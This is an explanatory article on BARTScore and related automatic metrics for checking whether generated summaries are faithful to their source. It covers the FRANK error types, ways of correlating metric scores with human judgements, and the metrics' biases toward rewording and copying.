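# BARTScore and FactCC as measures of faithfulness in generated text

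## What faithfulness means and how a metric for it is tested

BARTScore and FactCC are automatic measures of whether a generated text keeps to its source. The text is usually a program's summary of a news article, a few sentences long, and the measure computes a score from the article and the summary. Wojciech Kryściński and colleagues published FactCC in 2019. It is a classifier, a model that sorts its inputs into classes, trained on sentences into which a script has inserted errors. Weizhe Yuan, Graham Neubig and Pengfei Liu published BARTScore in 2021. It averages the log-probability that a text-generating model gives to each token (a word or piece of a word) of the summary. A log-probability is never above zero, and more expected tokens have log-probabilities closer to zero.

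Older measures are a poor guide to faithfulness. ROUGE, the standard score for summaries, counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with a reference summary written by a person. *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization* (Huang, Feng and colleagues, 2021) gives the example "I am having vacation in Hawaii". Adding "not" to this sentence reverses its meaning, but nearly all the words still match.

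### Faithfulness and truth

A summary is faithful to its source when the source supports everything in the summary, whether or not it is true in the world. Researchers also call this property factual consistency and sometimes, confusingly, factuality. *TRUE* (2022), a comparison of consistency metrics by Or Honovich and colleagues, applies this definition strictly because judging whether a claim is true in the world depends on what the judge knows and believes. Checking one text against another is a better-defined task.

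A true sentence can be unfaithful to its source. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) discuss a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith's selection as the Conservative candidate for mayor of London. The article never gives the year of the election, so a summary that mentions the "2016" election is unfaithful even though the year is correct. One model added the year, and so did the journalist who wrote the reference summary. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives a starker example, in which the source dates Google's founding to 2001 and the model answers 1998. The model's answer is correct, but it is unfaithful because it contradicts the source.

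The Google answer is an intrinsic error, one that distorts something the source contains. Another model's "former London mayor Sadiq Khan" is also intrinsic, since the article presents Khan as Goldsmith's likely rival for the job. The added year is an extrinsic error because the source neither supports nor contradicts it. The two types can be hard to tell apart. In an example from Huang and colleagues, an article on an Italian earthquake mentions no immediate reports of injuries, but the summary reports seven deaths. They call this extrinsic, though a reader could fairly call it a contradiction. Usage has also changed, and *HalluLens* (2025) defines extrinsic errors relative to a model's training data. Here, both terms are defined relative to the source.

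Maynez and colleagues would accept an addition that is true and improves the summary. But when their annotators checked the unfaithful summaries with the help of Wikipedia and Google, they found that over 90% of the extrinsic errors were also false.

### CNN/DM and XSum

Most tests of the two metrics on summaries use the news datasets CNN/DM and XSum. CNN/DM pairs about 300,000 articles from CNN and the Daily Mail with their editors' highlights, which average 49 words in three or four sentences. *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!* (Narayan, Cohen and Lapata, 2018) introduced XSum, which pairs each of 226,711 BBC articles with a one-sentence summary, averaging 23 words.

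The larger difference is how much the summaries copy from the source. An extractive summary consists of sentences copied from the source, while an abstractive one rewords it. In the CNN and Daily Mail (CNN/DM) reference summaries, about 17% of the words and about 54% of the two-word sequences are absent from the article. For XSum the figures are 36% and 83%. A system can do well on CNN/DM by copying the right sentences, but on XSum it has to rephrase, which is how most errors arise. Copying doesn't guarantee faithfulness either, as *Extractive is not Faithful* (2022) documents. For example, a summary may copy a sentence that opens with "they" but omit the earlier sentence that identifies who "they" are.

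Each reference summary in XSum is the article's own introductory sentence, which the dataset's builders separated from the body, so it may contain facts that appear nowhere in the remaining text. Maynez and colleagues had three annotators mark unsupported words in 500 of these human-written summaries. In 77% of them, all three agreed on at least one such word. A model trained on XSum therefore learns to imitate summaries, most of which are unfaithful by the strict definition.

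### The FRANK annotations

Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021) give the fullest account of what goes wrong in both datasets in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) still lists their benchmark among the standard sets for validating metrics. The benchmark sorts errors into seven types, which the researchers illustrate with one short passage about vaccines. In the passage, the US drug regulator, the FDA, approves the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, five years after the 2014 outbreak. Scientists first had to sequence the virus's DNA, then identify candidate vaccines, then run successful trials. A COVID-19 vaccine is unlikely within the year, although trials have begun.

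| Error type | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Relation | The verb does not fit the source | "The Ebola vaccine was rejected by the FDA in 2019." |
| Entity | The wrong person or thing takes part | "The COVID-19 vaccine was approved by the FDA in 2019." |
| Circumstance | The time, place or manner is wrong | "The first vaccine for Ebola was approved by the FDA in 2014." |
| Coreference | A pronoun refers to the wrong thing, or to nothing | A sentence on the Ebola vaccine, then "They say…", with nobody for "they" to mean |
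| Discourse link | Two statements stand in the wrong order or causal relation | Scientists run the trials first and sequence the DNA afterwards |
| Out of article | The source does not contain the information | "China has already started clinical trials of the COVID-19 vaccine." |
| Grammatical | The sentence is too garbled to check | "The Ebola vaccine accepted have already started." |

Pagnoni and colleagues sort errors into three groups. Semantic frame errors occur within a single statement and include relation, entity and circumstance errors. Discourse errors arise between statements and include coreference and discourse link errors. Content verifiability errors, which include out-of-article and grammatical errors, cannot be checked against the source. Out-of-article errors are the same as extrinsic errors, and they can be small. The China sentence contains one because the passage mentions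 trials but not China.

The team took 250 articles from each dataset and collected 2,250 summaries of them, from five systems on CNN/DM and four on XSum. Three crowd workers judged whether each of the 4,942 sentences was factual and, if not, what type of error it contained. Workers had to pass a test, and the team regularly inserted deliberately corrupted sentences and blocked anyone who caught fewer than half of them.

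The workers' agreement, measured by kappa (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), was 0.58 on whether the text was factual and 0.39 on the type of error when all three saw one. The study also reports a higher figure, 0.86, but this compares the workers' majority vote with a single expert on 201 items. When two workers marked a coreference error and the third disagreed, the third saw no error at all about 70% of the time. The researchers suspect that people who have just read the article fill in the missing reference without noticing. A metric that caught such an error could therefore be marked down for it.

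By majority vote, 43% of the CNN/DM summaries and 92% of the XSum summaries contained at least one error. For the pointer-generator network, which can copy words directly from the source, the rates were about 26% on CNN/DM and 97% on XSum. The most common errors were entity and coreference errors on CNN/DM, and out-of-article and entity errors on XSum. XSum summaries are one sentence long, which leaves almost no room for discourse errors.

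Those percentages count a whole summary as unfaithful if even one sentence is. When Pagnoni and colleagues test metrics, they instead average the sentence verdicts into a score between 0 and 1. The choice matters because people do not seem to apply the strict rule. *Averaging Bias* (2026) reports that human labels for whole summaries behave more like an average over sentences. It also reports that some sentences people had labelled faithful contain plain mistakes, such as a reference to Resolution 20-0386 where the source has 21-0386.

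### Comparing a metric with people

To test a metric, researchers run it on texts that people have already judged and measure how well its scores agree with the human ones. In an invented example, people rate five summaries from 1 to 5, and a rating of 4 or more counts as faithful.

| Summary | Human rating | Label | Metric score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | faithful | 0.9 |
| B | 4 | faithful | 0.5 |
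| C | 3 | unfaithful | 0.6 |
| D | 2 | unfaithful | 0.4 |
| E | 1 | unfaithful | 0.1 |

**Pearson correlation** measures how close the points lie to a straight line. With metric scores $x_i$ and human scores $z_i$,

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)(z_i-\bar z)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2 \sum_i (z_i-\bar z)^2}} = \frac{1.7}{\sqrt{0.34 \times 10}} \approx 0.92.$$

**Spearman correlation** depends only on how the summaries are ranked. With no ties, it equals $1 - 6\sum d_i^2 / (n(n^2-1))$, where $d_i$ is the difference between a summary's two ranks and $n$ is the number of summaries. Only B and C have swapped places, so $\sum d_i^2$ is 2 and the correlation is 0.90.

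**ROC AUC** needs only the labels. It is the probability that a random faithful summary scores higher than a random unfaithful one, so random guessing gives 50%. The table has six such pairs, and the metric ranks five correctly (it scores B below C), for an AUC of 83%.

**Balanced accuracy** needs a cut-off as well. If scores of 0.5 and above count as faithful, both faithful summaries pass and two of the three unfaithful ones fail, so balanced accuracy is the mean of 100% and 67%, or 83%. Raising the cut-off to 0.55 makes B, a faithful summary, fail too, which lowers balanced accuracy to 58% but leaves ROC AUC unchanged. Averaging the two rates keeps the larger class from dominating the result. A checker that rejected every XSum summary in FRANK would be right 92% of the time, but its balanced accuracy would be 50%.

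**Pairwise ranking accuracy** is the share of system pairs for which a metric's ranking matches the human one. If the five rows were the average scores of five summarisation systems, the metric would order nine of the ten pairs as people do, so its accuracy would be 90%.

### Single summaries and whole systems

Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022), in *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*, separate two uses of a metric. Example-level evaluation asks whether it scores individual texts as people do, which matters to someone who wants to filter out bad summaries. System-level evaluation asks whether it can tell which system is better. For the system-level correlation, one first averages over the $M$ documents that each of $N$ systems has summarised:

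$$r_{\text{sys}} = \mathrm{corr}\left(\left\{\tfrac{1}{M}\textstyle\sum_j x_{ij},\; \tfrac{1}{M}\sum_j z_{ij}\right\}_{i=1}^{N}\right)$$

Averaging cancels the noise in individual scores, so a metric can be poor at judging single summaries and still rank systems well. In *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024) tested ROUGE-1, the single-word version of ROUGE, on 30 sets of human ratings covering several kinds of generated text. Its average correlation with the human ratings was 0.53 at system level, but −0.02, effectively zero, among outputs from the same system.

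System-level figures are imprecise because they rest on few points, often about 16 systems. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) reports a 95% confidence interval of −0.09 to 0.84 for the correlation between human ratings and ROUGE-2, the two-word version of ROUGE. Those ratings are for relevance, but small samples cause the same problem for faithfulness. The figures also depend heavily on which systems are in the pool, because a weak system and a strong one are easy to rank. Durmus and colleagues ranked 16 systems on CNN/DM by density, a crude measure of how long the copied stretches in a summary are. Density put 81% of all pairs in the right order of faithfulness, but only 40% of pairs among the systems that were both abstractive and faithful, which is below the 50% expected by chance.

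Pooling all the summaries and computing a single correlation does not solve this. Suppose system P has two summaries with human scores of 1.0 and 0.8, and the metric gives them 0.7 and 0.9. System Q's two summaries have human scores of 0.4 and 0.2, and the metric gives them 0.1 and 0.3. The metric ranks each system's summaries in the wrong order, yet the pooled Pearson correlation is 0.80 because the metric correctly scores P's summaries higher than Q's.

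Pagnoni and colleagues found this pattern in FRANK. They plotted metric scores against human scores for two metrics, including FactCC, and the line through all the data was much steeper than the lines through each system's summaries on each dataset. With error rates of 43% and 92% in the two datasets, a metric that only detected whether a summary came from XSum would correlate at about 0.5 with the faithful-or-not labels.

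Their remedy is partial correlation. They predict each metric score $M$ from a variable $C$ that records only which system and dataset the summary came from, do the same for the human score $H$, and correlate what is left over:

$$\Delta M = M - \hat w_M C, \qquad \Delta H = H - \hat w_H C, \qquad \rho(\Delta M, \Delta H)$$

Since $C$ is only a group label, this amounts to subtracting each group's average. In the example with P and Q, the correlation drops from 0.80 to −1. In FRANK, every metric tested, including FactCC, correlated only weakly with the human scores after this adjustment.

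Other papers draw different lessons about pooling. *TRUE* replaces correlations with example-level ROC AUC, which is easier to interpret but does not remove the confounding. It treats FRANK as one dataset, combining CNN/DM and XSum summaries, and on the full FRANK data the XSum detector would reach an AUC above 75%. Gao and colleagues compared 12 correlation measures and found that pooled Pearson was the best at telling metrics apart and ranked them most stably. A measure can do both and still reward the wrong thing. They also pooled within one dataset at a time, so the gap between CNN/DM and XSum does not affect their results.

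Partial correlation has a drawback too, because it removes real differences between systems along with the spurious ones. A metric's partial correlation therefore does not improve when the metric correctly scores an error-prone system lower. Partial correlation is suited to testing whether a metric can identify which summaries to trust within one system's output. Someone choosing between two systems still needs the system-level ranking, preferably among systems of similar quality.

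## How BARTScore computes its score

BARTScore scores a text using the probability that a text-generation model assigns to it. The premise is that a summarisation model, given an article, should assign a higher probability to a good summary than to one with unsupported content. Yuan, Neubig and Liu (2021) argue in *BARTSCORE* that this makes fuller use of a pre-trained model than earlier metrics did. BERTScore, for example, compares a model's internal representations of the words in two texts but doesn't use the layer that predicts words.

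### The model behind the score

BARTScore uses BART, a model that Lewis, Liu and colleagues built from an encoder and a decoder (*BART*, 2019). The encoder reads the whole input at once, so its representation of each token draws on the words before and after it. The decoder writes the output from left to right. At each step, it uses the tokens written so far and, through cross-attention, the encoder's representation of every source token to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next.

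Lewis and colleagues trained BART to reconstruct original text from a corrupted version. They took 160 GB of news, books, stories and web pages, masked 30% of the tokens in each document and shuffled the sentences. A single mask could replace several words, so the model also had to predict how many were missing. Summarisation is a similar task, since the output repeats much of the input in altered form, and BART performed well after further training (fine-tuning) on it.

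Lewis and colleagues point out that if the damage removes everything from the input, BART becomes an ordinary language model, which predicts each word from the previous ones alone. So the decoder can give a sentence a fairly high probability with little information from the source.

### From token probabilities to one number

BART writes nothing when it computes a BARTScore. The summary already exists, and the calculation runs the decoder along it:

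1. The encoder reads the source.
2. The decoder computes its probabilities for the first token. The calculation looks up the one for the summary's actual first token, whichever token the model ranks highest.
3. The decoder receives that actual token, computes its probabilities for the second, and so on to the end of the summary.
4. The calculation takes the logarithm of each probability and averages the results.

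The third step affects how much an error lowers the score. In the vaccine passage from FRANK, the false summary "The COVID-19 vaccine was approved by the FDA in 2019" has its first error at the second word, "COVID-19", which may get a low probability. The decoder then predicts the next word with "COVID-19" as context, so "vaccine" is easy to predict. The error lowers the score at "COVID-19" and perhaps again at a later word that conflicts with it, such as "approved". The other words can score as well as they would in a true summary.

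For a source $\mathbf{x}$, a summary $\mathbf{y}$ of $m$ tokens and a model with parameters $\theta$, the probability of the whole summary is a product:

$$p(\mathbf{y}\mid\mathbf{x},\theta)=\prod_{t=1}^{m}p(y_t\mid y_{<t},\mathbf{x},\theta)$$

Here $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. BARTScore in its general form is a weighted sum of the logarithms:

$$\text{BARTScore}=\sum_{t=1}^{m}\omega_t\log p(y_t\mid y_{<t},\mathbf{x},\theta)$$

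Yuan and colleagues give every token the same weight, and the released code, *bart_score.py*, divides the sum by the number of tokens, so $\omega_t=1/m$. Without the division, longer summaries would tend to score lower because each extra token lowers the sum. Twenty tokens with a probability of 0.5 each have a joint probability of about one in a million, and forty have about one in a trillion, but the average log-probability is −0.69 in both cases. Raising $e$ to the power of the score gives the geometric mean of the token probabilities, here 0.5.

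Weighting every token equally seems crude, since a wrong name matters more than an odd preposition. Yuan and colleagues tried ignoring very common words such as "the", giving rarer words more weight, and weighting each token by its prior probability, but none of these did better than equal weights. They report this in a footnote without figures, so it is unclear whether any of the three helped with faithfulness in particular.

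### Four directions

The formula scores any text given any other text, and Yuan and colleagues use it in four ways.

| Direction | What BART reads | What it scores | Intended use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source to summary | Source | Summary | Faithfulness, and also relevance, coherence and fluency |
| Reference to summary | Reference | Summary | Precision: how far the reference backs the summary |
| Summary to reference | Summary | Reference | Recall: how much of the reference's content the summary covers |
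| Both of the last two | Each in turn | The other | Overall overlap in meaning, as in translation |

The last row is a plain average of precision and recall. (The F-score in most other fields is a harmonic mean.)

Only the source-to-summary direction checks a summary against its source, and it needs no reference. The other directions depend on the quality of the reference, which is a serious problem on XSum, where most references are unfaithful. For example, a summary that repeated the unsupported "2016" from the reference on Zac Goldsmith would score higher for it.

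Yuan and colleagues use one source-to-summary score for all four qualities in the first row, comparing it with human ratings of faithfulness, coherence, fluency and relevance. A fluent summary with a wrong date can therefore get the same score as a clumsy one with the right date.

### Checkpoints and prompts

Researchers can also change the model's checkpoint, its saved set of trained parameters. Yuan and colleagues compare three checkpoints. Plain BARTScore uses BART with only the text-repair training. BARTScore-CNN uses a public checkpoint fine-tuned to summarise CNN/DM articles, and this is the default in the released code. For BARTScore-CNN-Para, they trained that checkpoint further on 30,000 pairs from ParaBank2, a collection of English paraphrases. The training made one pass through the data and took less than an hour on two graphics cards.

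The paraphrase training suits comparisons between a translation and its reference, which should mean the same thing. A summary isn't meant to paraphrase its article, and on faithfulness data BARTScore-CNN agrees with human judgments better than the paraphrase-trained version does. Yuan and colleagues also tried T5 and PEGASUS, two other encoder-decoder models, on translation data and saw no gain over BART.

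A fourth variant keeps the parameters unchanged and adds a prompt, a short phrase at the end of the source or the start of the scored text. For the source-to-summary direction, Yuan and colleagues started from "in summary" and collected 70 similar phrases, such as "in a nutshell" and "to cut a long story short". They put each phrase in front of the summary, computed the BARTScore of the combined text, and averaged the 70 scores. The phrase's tokens count towards each score, so the result partly reflects how probable the phrase itself is. Prompts help with measures of shared content, but only a few help with faithfulness.

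### What BARTScore has learned, and from what

Yuan and colleagues describe BARTScore as unsupervised, meaning that its training uses no human ratings. The underlying model was trained on a large amount of ordinary text and, in the CNN version, on news highlights written by editors, which it learned to imitate. The training data doesn't label summaries as faithful or unfaithful, and it has no pairs showing the same sentence with and without an error. Yuan and colleagues did use human ratings at one point outside training, when they chose the prompt "such as" for translation by searching for the best performer on an earlier year's evaluation data.

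Anyone with articles and summaries from a new field can train a BARTScore for it, and Yuan and colleagues suggest that better summarisers could be used directly as better metrics. In *How Far are We from Robust Long Abstractive Summarization?*, Koh, Ju and colleagues (2022) trained versions for scientific papers and US government reports, which took about four days per dataset on one graphics card. On the government reports, scores from the version trained on such reports agreed with human judgements far better than scores from the version trained on scientific papers.

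The drawback is that the model learns whatever its training examples contain. It learns faithfulness only to the extent that the reference summaries are faithful, and it learns their length, vocabulary and phrasing along with it.

### No natural threshold

BARTScore has an upper limit of zero, which a text would reach only if BART assigned every token a probability of 1, and it has no lower limit. BART was not trained to distinguish faithful from unfaithful text, so no point on the scale separates the two, and a score of −1 is neither good nor bad in itself.

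The scale also shifts with the checkpoint. The documentation for the released code, *BARTScore* (2021), gives the example of scoring "This is fun." from "This is interesting." BARTScore-CNN gives a score of −2.51, and the version with paraphrase training gives −2.34. The gap of 0.17 comes entirely from the model, since the texts are identical. Someone who compared two systems' scores from different checkpoints could easily mistake such a gap for a difference in quality.

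BARTScore comparisons are most reliable between summaries of the same source scored by the same checkpoint. They are less reliable across sources, because an article on an obscure subject can lower the probability the model assigns to any summary, good or bad. To compute balanced accuracy, researchers have to choose a cut-off score using human-labelled texts, and there is little reason to expect that cut-off to work for another checkpoint or another kind of text.

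Some users rescale the score. *Improving LLM-Powered EDA Assistants with RAFT* (2025), a paper on assistants for chip design, calls the raw values "difficult to explain" and divides the score of the reference given itself by the score of the answer given the reference. If these are −0.3 and −0.9, the result is 0.33. The paper describes the range as 0 to 1, but the result exceeds 1 if an answer scores higher than the reference, as a short, predictable answer could. The rescaling also requires a reference, and a value of 0.33 is no easier to label as faithful or unfaithful than −0.9.

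### The 1,024-token limit

BART reads at most 1,024 tokens, so the released code truncates longer sources and summaries to that length. BARTScore then scores a claim supported only by the removed text as if the source did not support it. Other implementations can have lower limits, such as the 256-token default in LM-Polygraph's *Source code for lm_polygraph.generation_metrics.bart_score*. That default suits the short reference texts that library compares, but it would remove most of a long news article.

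Truncating a long document can remove most of the content that its summary draws on. Koh and colleagues had annotators trace each sentence of the reference summaries back to its source paragraph. A model given only the first 1,024 tokens would miss about 80% of that content in both the scientific papers and the government reports. The researchers extended BART's input to roughly 8,000 tokens with a form of attention that needs less computation, which reduced the loss to about 20%.

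*LongDocFACTScore* (Bishop, Xie and Ananiadou, 2023) leaves BART unchanged but selects which parts of the source to score against. For each summary sentence, it finds the three most similar source sentences and joins each with the sentences on either side. It then scores the summary sentence against all three snippets, keeps the best score, and averages these scores over the summary. This lets it cover a document of any length. But because it scores each summary sentence separately, it is poorly suited to catching the discourse errors in FRANK, which appear only when two sentences are read together.

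### A faithful summary can score lower than a false one

Three hypothetical summaries of the same article are each twenty tokens long. The first is faithful and stays close to the article's wording, and BART gives each token a probability of 0.5. The second is the same except for one wrong name, which gets 0.01. The third is a faithful paraphrase with eight less usual tokens, which get 0.2 each.

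| Summary | Token probabilities | Sum of logarithms | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful, close wording | 20 at 0.5 | −13.86 | −0.69 |
| One wrong name | 19 at 0.5, 1 at 0.01 | −17.78 | −0.89 |
| Faithful paraphrase | 12 at 0.5, 8 at 0.2 | −21.19 | −1.06 |

The wrong name lowers the score, so BARTScore ranks the first two correctly. But it scores the paraphrase below the summary with the error, and would have done so even if only five tokens had been reworded. The false summary would score as low as the paraphrase only if BART gave the wrong name a probability of about 0.0003, some thirty times lower than it did.

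Because BARTScore averages over tokens, the same wrong name lowers the score by 0.20 in a summary of twenty tokens but by only 0.07 in one of sixty. Averaging is therefore incompatible with the strict rule that one unsupported statement makes a whole summary unfaithful.

BARTScore measures how probable a text is under the model, given the source. A text can be probable because the source supports it, but also because its phrasing is familiar, it is grammatical, or it fits what the model has learned about the world. *Factual Consistency Evaluation for Text Summarization via Counterfactual Estimation* (Xie, Sun and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an article about red maple leaves. A summariser may well still give "green" a high probability if "green leaves" was common in its training data.

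BART's own summaries contain additions of this kind. In an example from Lewis and colleagues, a version trained on XSum summarises an article on coral reefs off Fiji and attributes the research to the journal *Science*, which the article does not support. A model that generates such a phrase has assigned it a fairly high probability, and would do so again when scoring someone else's summary.

There is still good reason to expect BARTScore to work to some degree, because cross-attention gives the decoder direct access to names in the source but not to invented ones. Koh and colleagues take their results as a sign that summarisation models tend to give their own factual errors lower probabilities. However, they found BARTScore weak on entity errors, and suspect that BART treats a closely related name from the same document as a reasonable choice.

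One remedy is to measure the source's contribution directly. Xie and colleagues compute each token's probability twice, once with the full source and once with the relevant passages masked, and average the difference over the key words:

$$\text{CoCo}=\frac{1}{|Y'|}\sum_{y_t\in Y'}\big[p(y_t\mid X,y_{<t})-p(y_t\mid X',y_{<t})\big]$$

$Y'$ is the set of key words, $X$ is the source and $X'$ is its masked version. Suppose "maple" has a probability of 0.40 with the source and 0.02 without it, while "green" has 0.30 either way. "Maple" then contributes 0.38 and "green" contributes nothing, though their raw probabilities with the source were similar. Xie and colleagues leave out function words because these are so predictable that they would dominate the average. Yuan and colleagues report in a footnote that they found no benefit from ignoring common words, but the two findings are not directly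 comparable because CoCo also subtracts the masked probability.

The idea is still in use in *COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026), which changes one fact in the source, for instance "three quarters" of primary schools to "two thirds", and measures how much the summary's log-probabilities change. It is designed to find facts that a summary omits, but it depends on the same separation between what the source contributes and what the model would have predicted without it.

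### Reweighting by error analysis

*Toward Human-Like Evaluation for Natural Language Generation with Error Analysis* (Lu, Ding and colleagues, 2023) proposes BARTScore++, which keeps BARTScore's probabilities but tries to fix the uniform average. Professional translation raters mark errors as major or minor and weight them differently. BARTScore++ imitates this by correcting the text and measuring how much the score improves.

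The method first sets aside texts too garbled to repair. For the others, it finds the token with the lowest probability and takes the ten tokens that BART ranks highest at that position. It tries deleting that token, replacing it with one of the ten, or inserting one of the ten, and keeps the edit that gives the best BARTScore. It repeats this until the score stops rising or it reaches a fixed number of rounds. In the paper's example, the reference is "Mike goes to the bookstore." and the text under test is "Jerry goes to bookstore happily."

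| Round | First word | goes | to | bookstore | happily | Full stop | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Jerry −15.16 | −1.64 | −0.48 | −5.30 | −14.51 | −0.02 | −3.89 |
| 1 | Mike −4.06 | −1.56 | −0.54 | −5.50 | −14.42 | −0.03 | −2.59 |
| 2 | Mike −4.06 | −1.56 | −0.54 | −5.50 | deleted | −0.06 | −1.45 |

(The scores are closer to zero than the averages of the values shown, probably because the code also counts word fragments and the markers at the start and end of the text.)

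The two real errors stand out, but "bookstore" is correct and still gets −5.30, most likely because "the" is missing before it. In a longer example from an earlier version of the paper, by Lu, Ding and colleagues (2022), "friend" rises from −4.78 to −0.10 once the method inserts "my" before it, which supports this reading. A correct word can therefore get a low value because of an error next to it.

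Write $B(\mathbf{y})$ for the BARTScore of the original text, $B(\mathbf{y}^*)$ for that of the corrected text and $B(\mathbf{r})$ for that of the reference, all given the reference. The improvement from correction, $B(\mathbf{y}^*)-B(\mathbf{y})$, measures what Lu and colleagues call explicit errors. The remaining distance, $B(\mathbf{r})-B(\mathbf{y}^*)$, measures implicit ones, such as awkward style. The final score is

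$$\text{BARTScore++}=-\big(\omega_{\text{exp}}[B(\mathbf{y}^*)-B(\mathbf{y})]+\omega_{\text{imp}}[B(\mathbf{r})-B(\mathbf{y}^*)]\big)$$

The two weights add up to 1. When the metric judges the faithfulness of a summary, the source takes the place of the reference.

In a translation example from the BARTScore++ paper, the reference describes the "grand opening ceremony" of a Beijing airport. One system wrote "commissioning ceremony" and another wrote "delivery ceremony", which professional raters judged to be worse. BARTScore gave the worse translation a higher score, −1.37 against −1.54. BARTScore++ corrects the order when explicit errors are weighted 1.7 times as heavily as implicit ones, giving "delivery ceremony" −0.33 and "commissioning ceremony" −0.31. By the formula, any ratio below about 1.5 would leave "delivery ceremony" ahead.

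BARTScore++ beat the leading metrics in 19 of 25 test settings across translation, summarisation and the description of structured data. Its gains on faithfulness are small. Its accuracy was 84.18%, against 83.65% for BARTScore-CNN, on a set of 373 sentence pairs that each contain one correct and one incorrect summary sentence. The difference is two pairs, which puts BARTScore++ one pair above the human baseline. The correlation with human judgements on two sets of rated summaries rose from 0.735 to 0.740 for CNN/DM and from 0.184 to 0.193 for XSum.

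Even these gains are weak evidence for the idea behind the method. Lu and colleagues list a separate ratio of explicit to implicit weight for each test set. The ratios for the four faithfulness test sets are 0.75, 0.85, 0.90 and 1.00, so the errors that the method corrects never count for more than the rest. At a ratio of 1, which they use for the CNN/DM summaries, $B(\mathbf{y}^*)$ cancels out of the formula and leaves half of $B(\mathbf{y})-B(\mathbf{r})$. The correction step then has no effect on the score, and the improvement must come from subtracting $B(\mathbf{r})$.

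The method is also less convenient than BARTScore, which needs no human ratings. For new data, Lu and colleagues recommend choosing the ratio with the help of two or three professional evaluators and more than 100 rated samples. The method is also slower, taking 1.3 to 2.2 seconds per sentence, compared with 0.9 for BARTScore with prompts.

The faithful paraphrase from the twenty-token example would probably do no better under BARTScore++. Its least probable tokens are the eight reworded ones, so the method would "correct" those first and count the improvement as explicit error. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their corrections rely entirely on BART's probabilities and can lead to false judgements.

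## What misleads BARTScore

Wording, copying and the model that wrote the summary all affect BARTScore, whether or not the summary is faithful. Researchers have measured several of these effects, mostly by making controlled edits to summaries and rescoring them.

### Rewording

BARTScore gives a faithful summary a lower score when it uses less predictable words than the source. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein, 2025) measured this effect on human-written summaries of long documents. It used 351 summaries of judgments by the European Court of Human Rights, 260 of science fiction stories, and 100 long answers drawn from computer science papers. GPT-4o produced seven edited versions of each. Five edits reworded or shortened the summary, one added negations that were meant to preserve the meaning, and one inserted a sentence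 from the source. None of these edits should make a summary less faithful, so a reliable metric's score should barely change.

The researchers ran BARTScore-CNN and five other metrics, but not FactCC. They raised $e$ to the power of each BARTScore, so the table gives typical token probabilities.

| Edit | Court judgments | Science fiction | Computer science |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
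| Synonyms | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Shortening | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Paraphrase | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Smaller vocabulary | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Simpler sentences | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Added negations | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Inserted source sentence | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.06 |

On the court judgments, the five rewording edits lowered BARTScore by 31% to 56%, and synonyms had the largest effect. MiniCheck, a newer classifier that checks claims against a document, stayed within 0.01 of its original score of 0.84 under the same edits.

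Mujahid and colleagues describe BARTScore as fairly consistent on the other two datasets and suggest that long sentences and legal jargon make it less stable. But the scores on those two datasets start at 0.03, so they can't fall much in absolute terms. A drop from 0.03 to 0.02 is a loss of about a third, though rounding to two decimals makes the true size uncertain. BARTScore may therefore be no more robust on science fiction than on law.

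The result for negation is weaker evidence because some of those edits changed the meaning. An automatic check found that 54% to 68% of the sentences in the negated summaries contradicted the original, compared with at most about 5% for any other edit. The researchers respond that the check works on one sentence at a time and can miss the meaning of the whole. Yet one of their own examples changes a statement that certain neural networks learn from observations into a statement that they do not, and a metric should give that edit a lower score.

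The stress test also doesn't compare the effect of rewording with the effect of a real error. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) made that comparison on shorter documents in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, the paper whose method the stress test adapts. They used summaries with known errors and versions that people had corrected, and found that harmless edits changed some metrics' scores more than the corrections did. They didn't test BARTScore or FactCC.

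Mujahid and colleagues recommend training metrics on rewordings that keep the meaning. BARTScore-CNN-Para already has some training of this kind, so it may be more stable under rewording than BARTScore-CNN, but the stress test did not include it.

### Copying and repetition

Inserting a sentence from the source was the only edit that raised BARTScore, and it did so on all three datasets. BART can predict a copied sentence easily because the same words are in its input. On the court summaries, the average score rose from 0.16 to 0.23. These summaries have about four sentences on average, so the inserted sentence must have scored roughly 0.5 if the others kept their scores.

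He, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, tested the extreme case of copying by submitting each CNN/DM article as its own summary. The copied articles had a BARTScore-CNN source-to-summary score of −0.368, compared with −1.376 for the reference summaries. These scores correspond to typical token probabilities of 0.69 and 0.25.

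A copied article is useless as a summary but perfectly faithful, so its high score is not in itself a mistake. However, BARTScore gives a faithful summary in new words a much lower score. Copying can also hide an error. In the twenty-token example, the summary with the wrong name scored −0.89 and the faithful one −0.69. Adding twenty copied tokens at −0.368 each would raise the false summary's score to −0.63, above the faithful one's, without correcting the name.

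One possible fix is to sum the log-probabilities instead of averaging them. The copied articles then score −166, well below the reference summaries' −83, but He and colleagues point out that a sum favours very short summaries. They suggest checking each summary's length and its similarity to the source. Those checks would catch a copied article but could easily miss a single copied sentence.

Yuan and colleagues looked for a related bias in their own metric. They compared BARTScore-CNN's ranking of 24 systems, 10 extractive and 14 abstractive, with the human ranking on the REALSumm dataset. BARTScore was much better at telling good systems from bad among the abstractive ones than among the extractive ones. They expected this weakness to matter less as the field moved towards abstractive systems.

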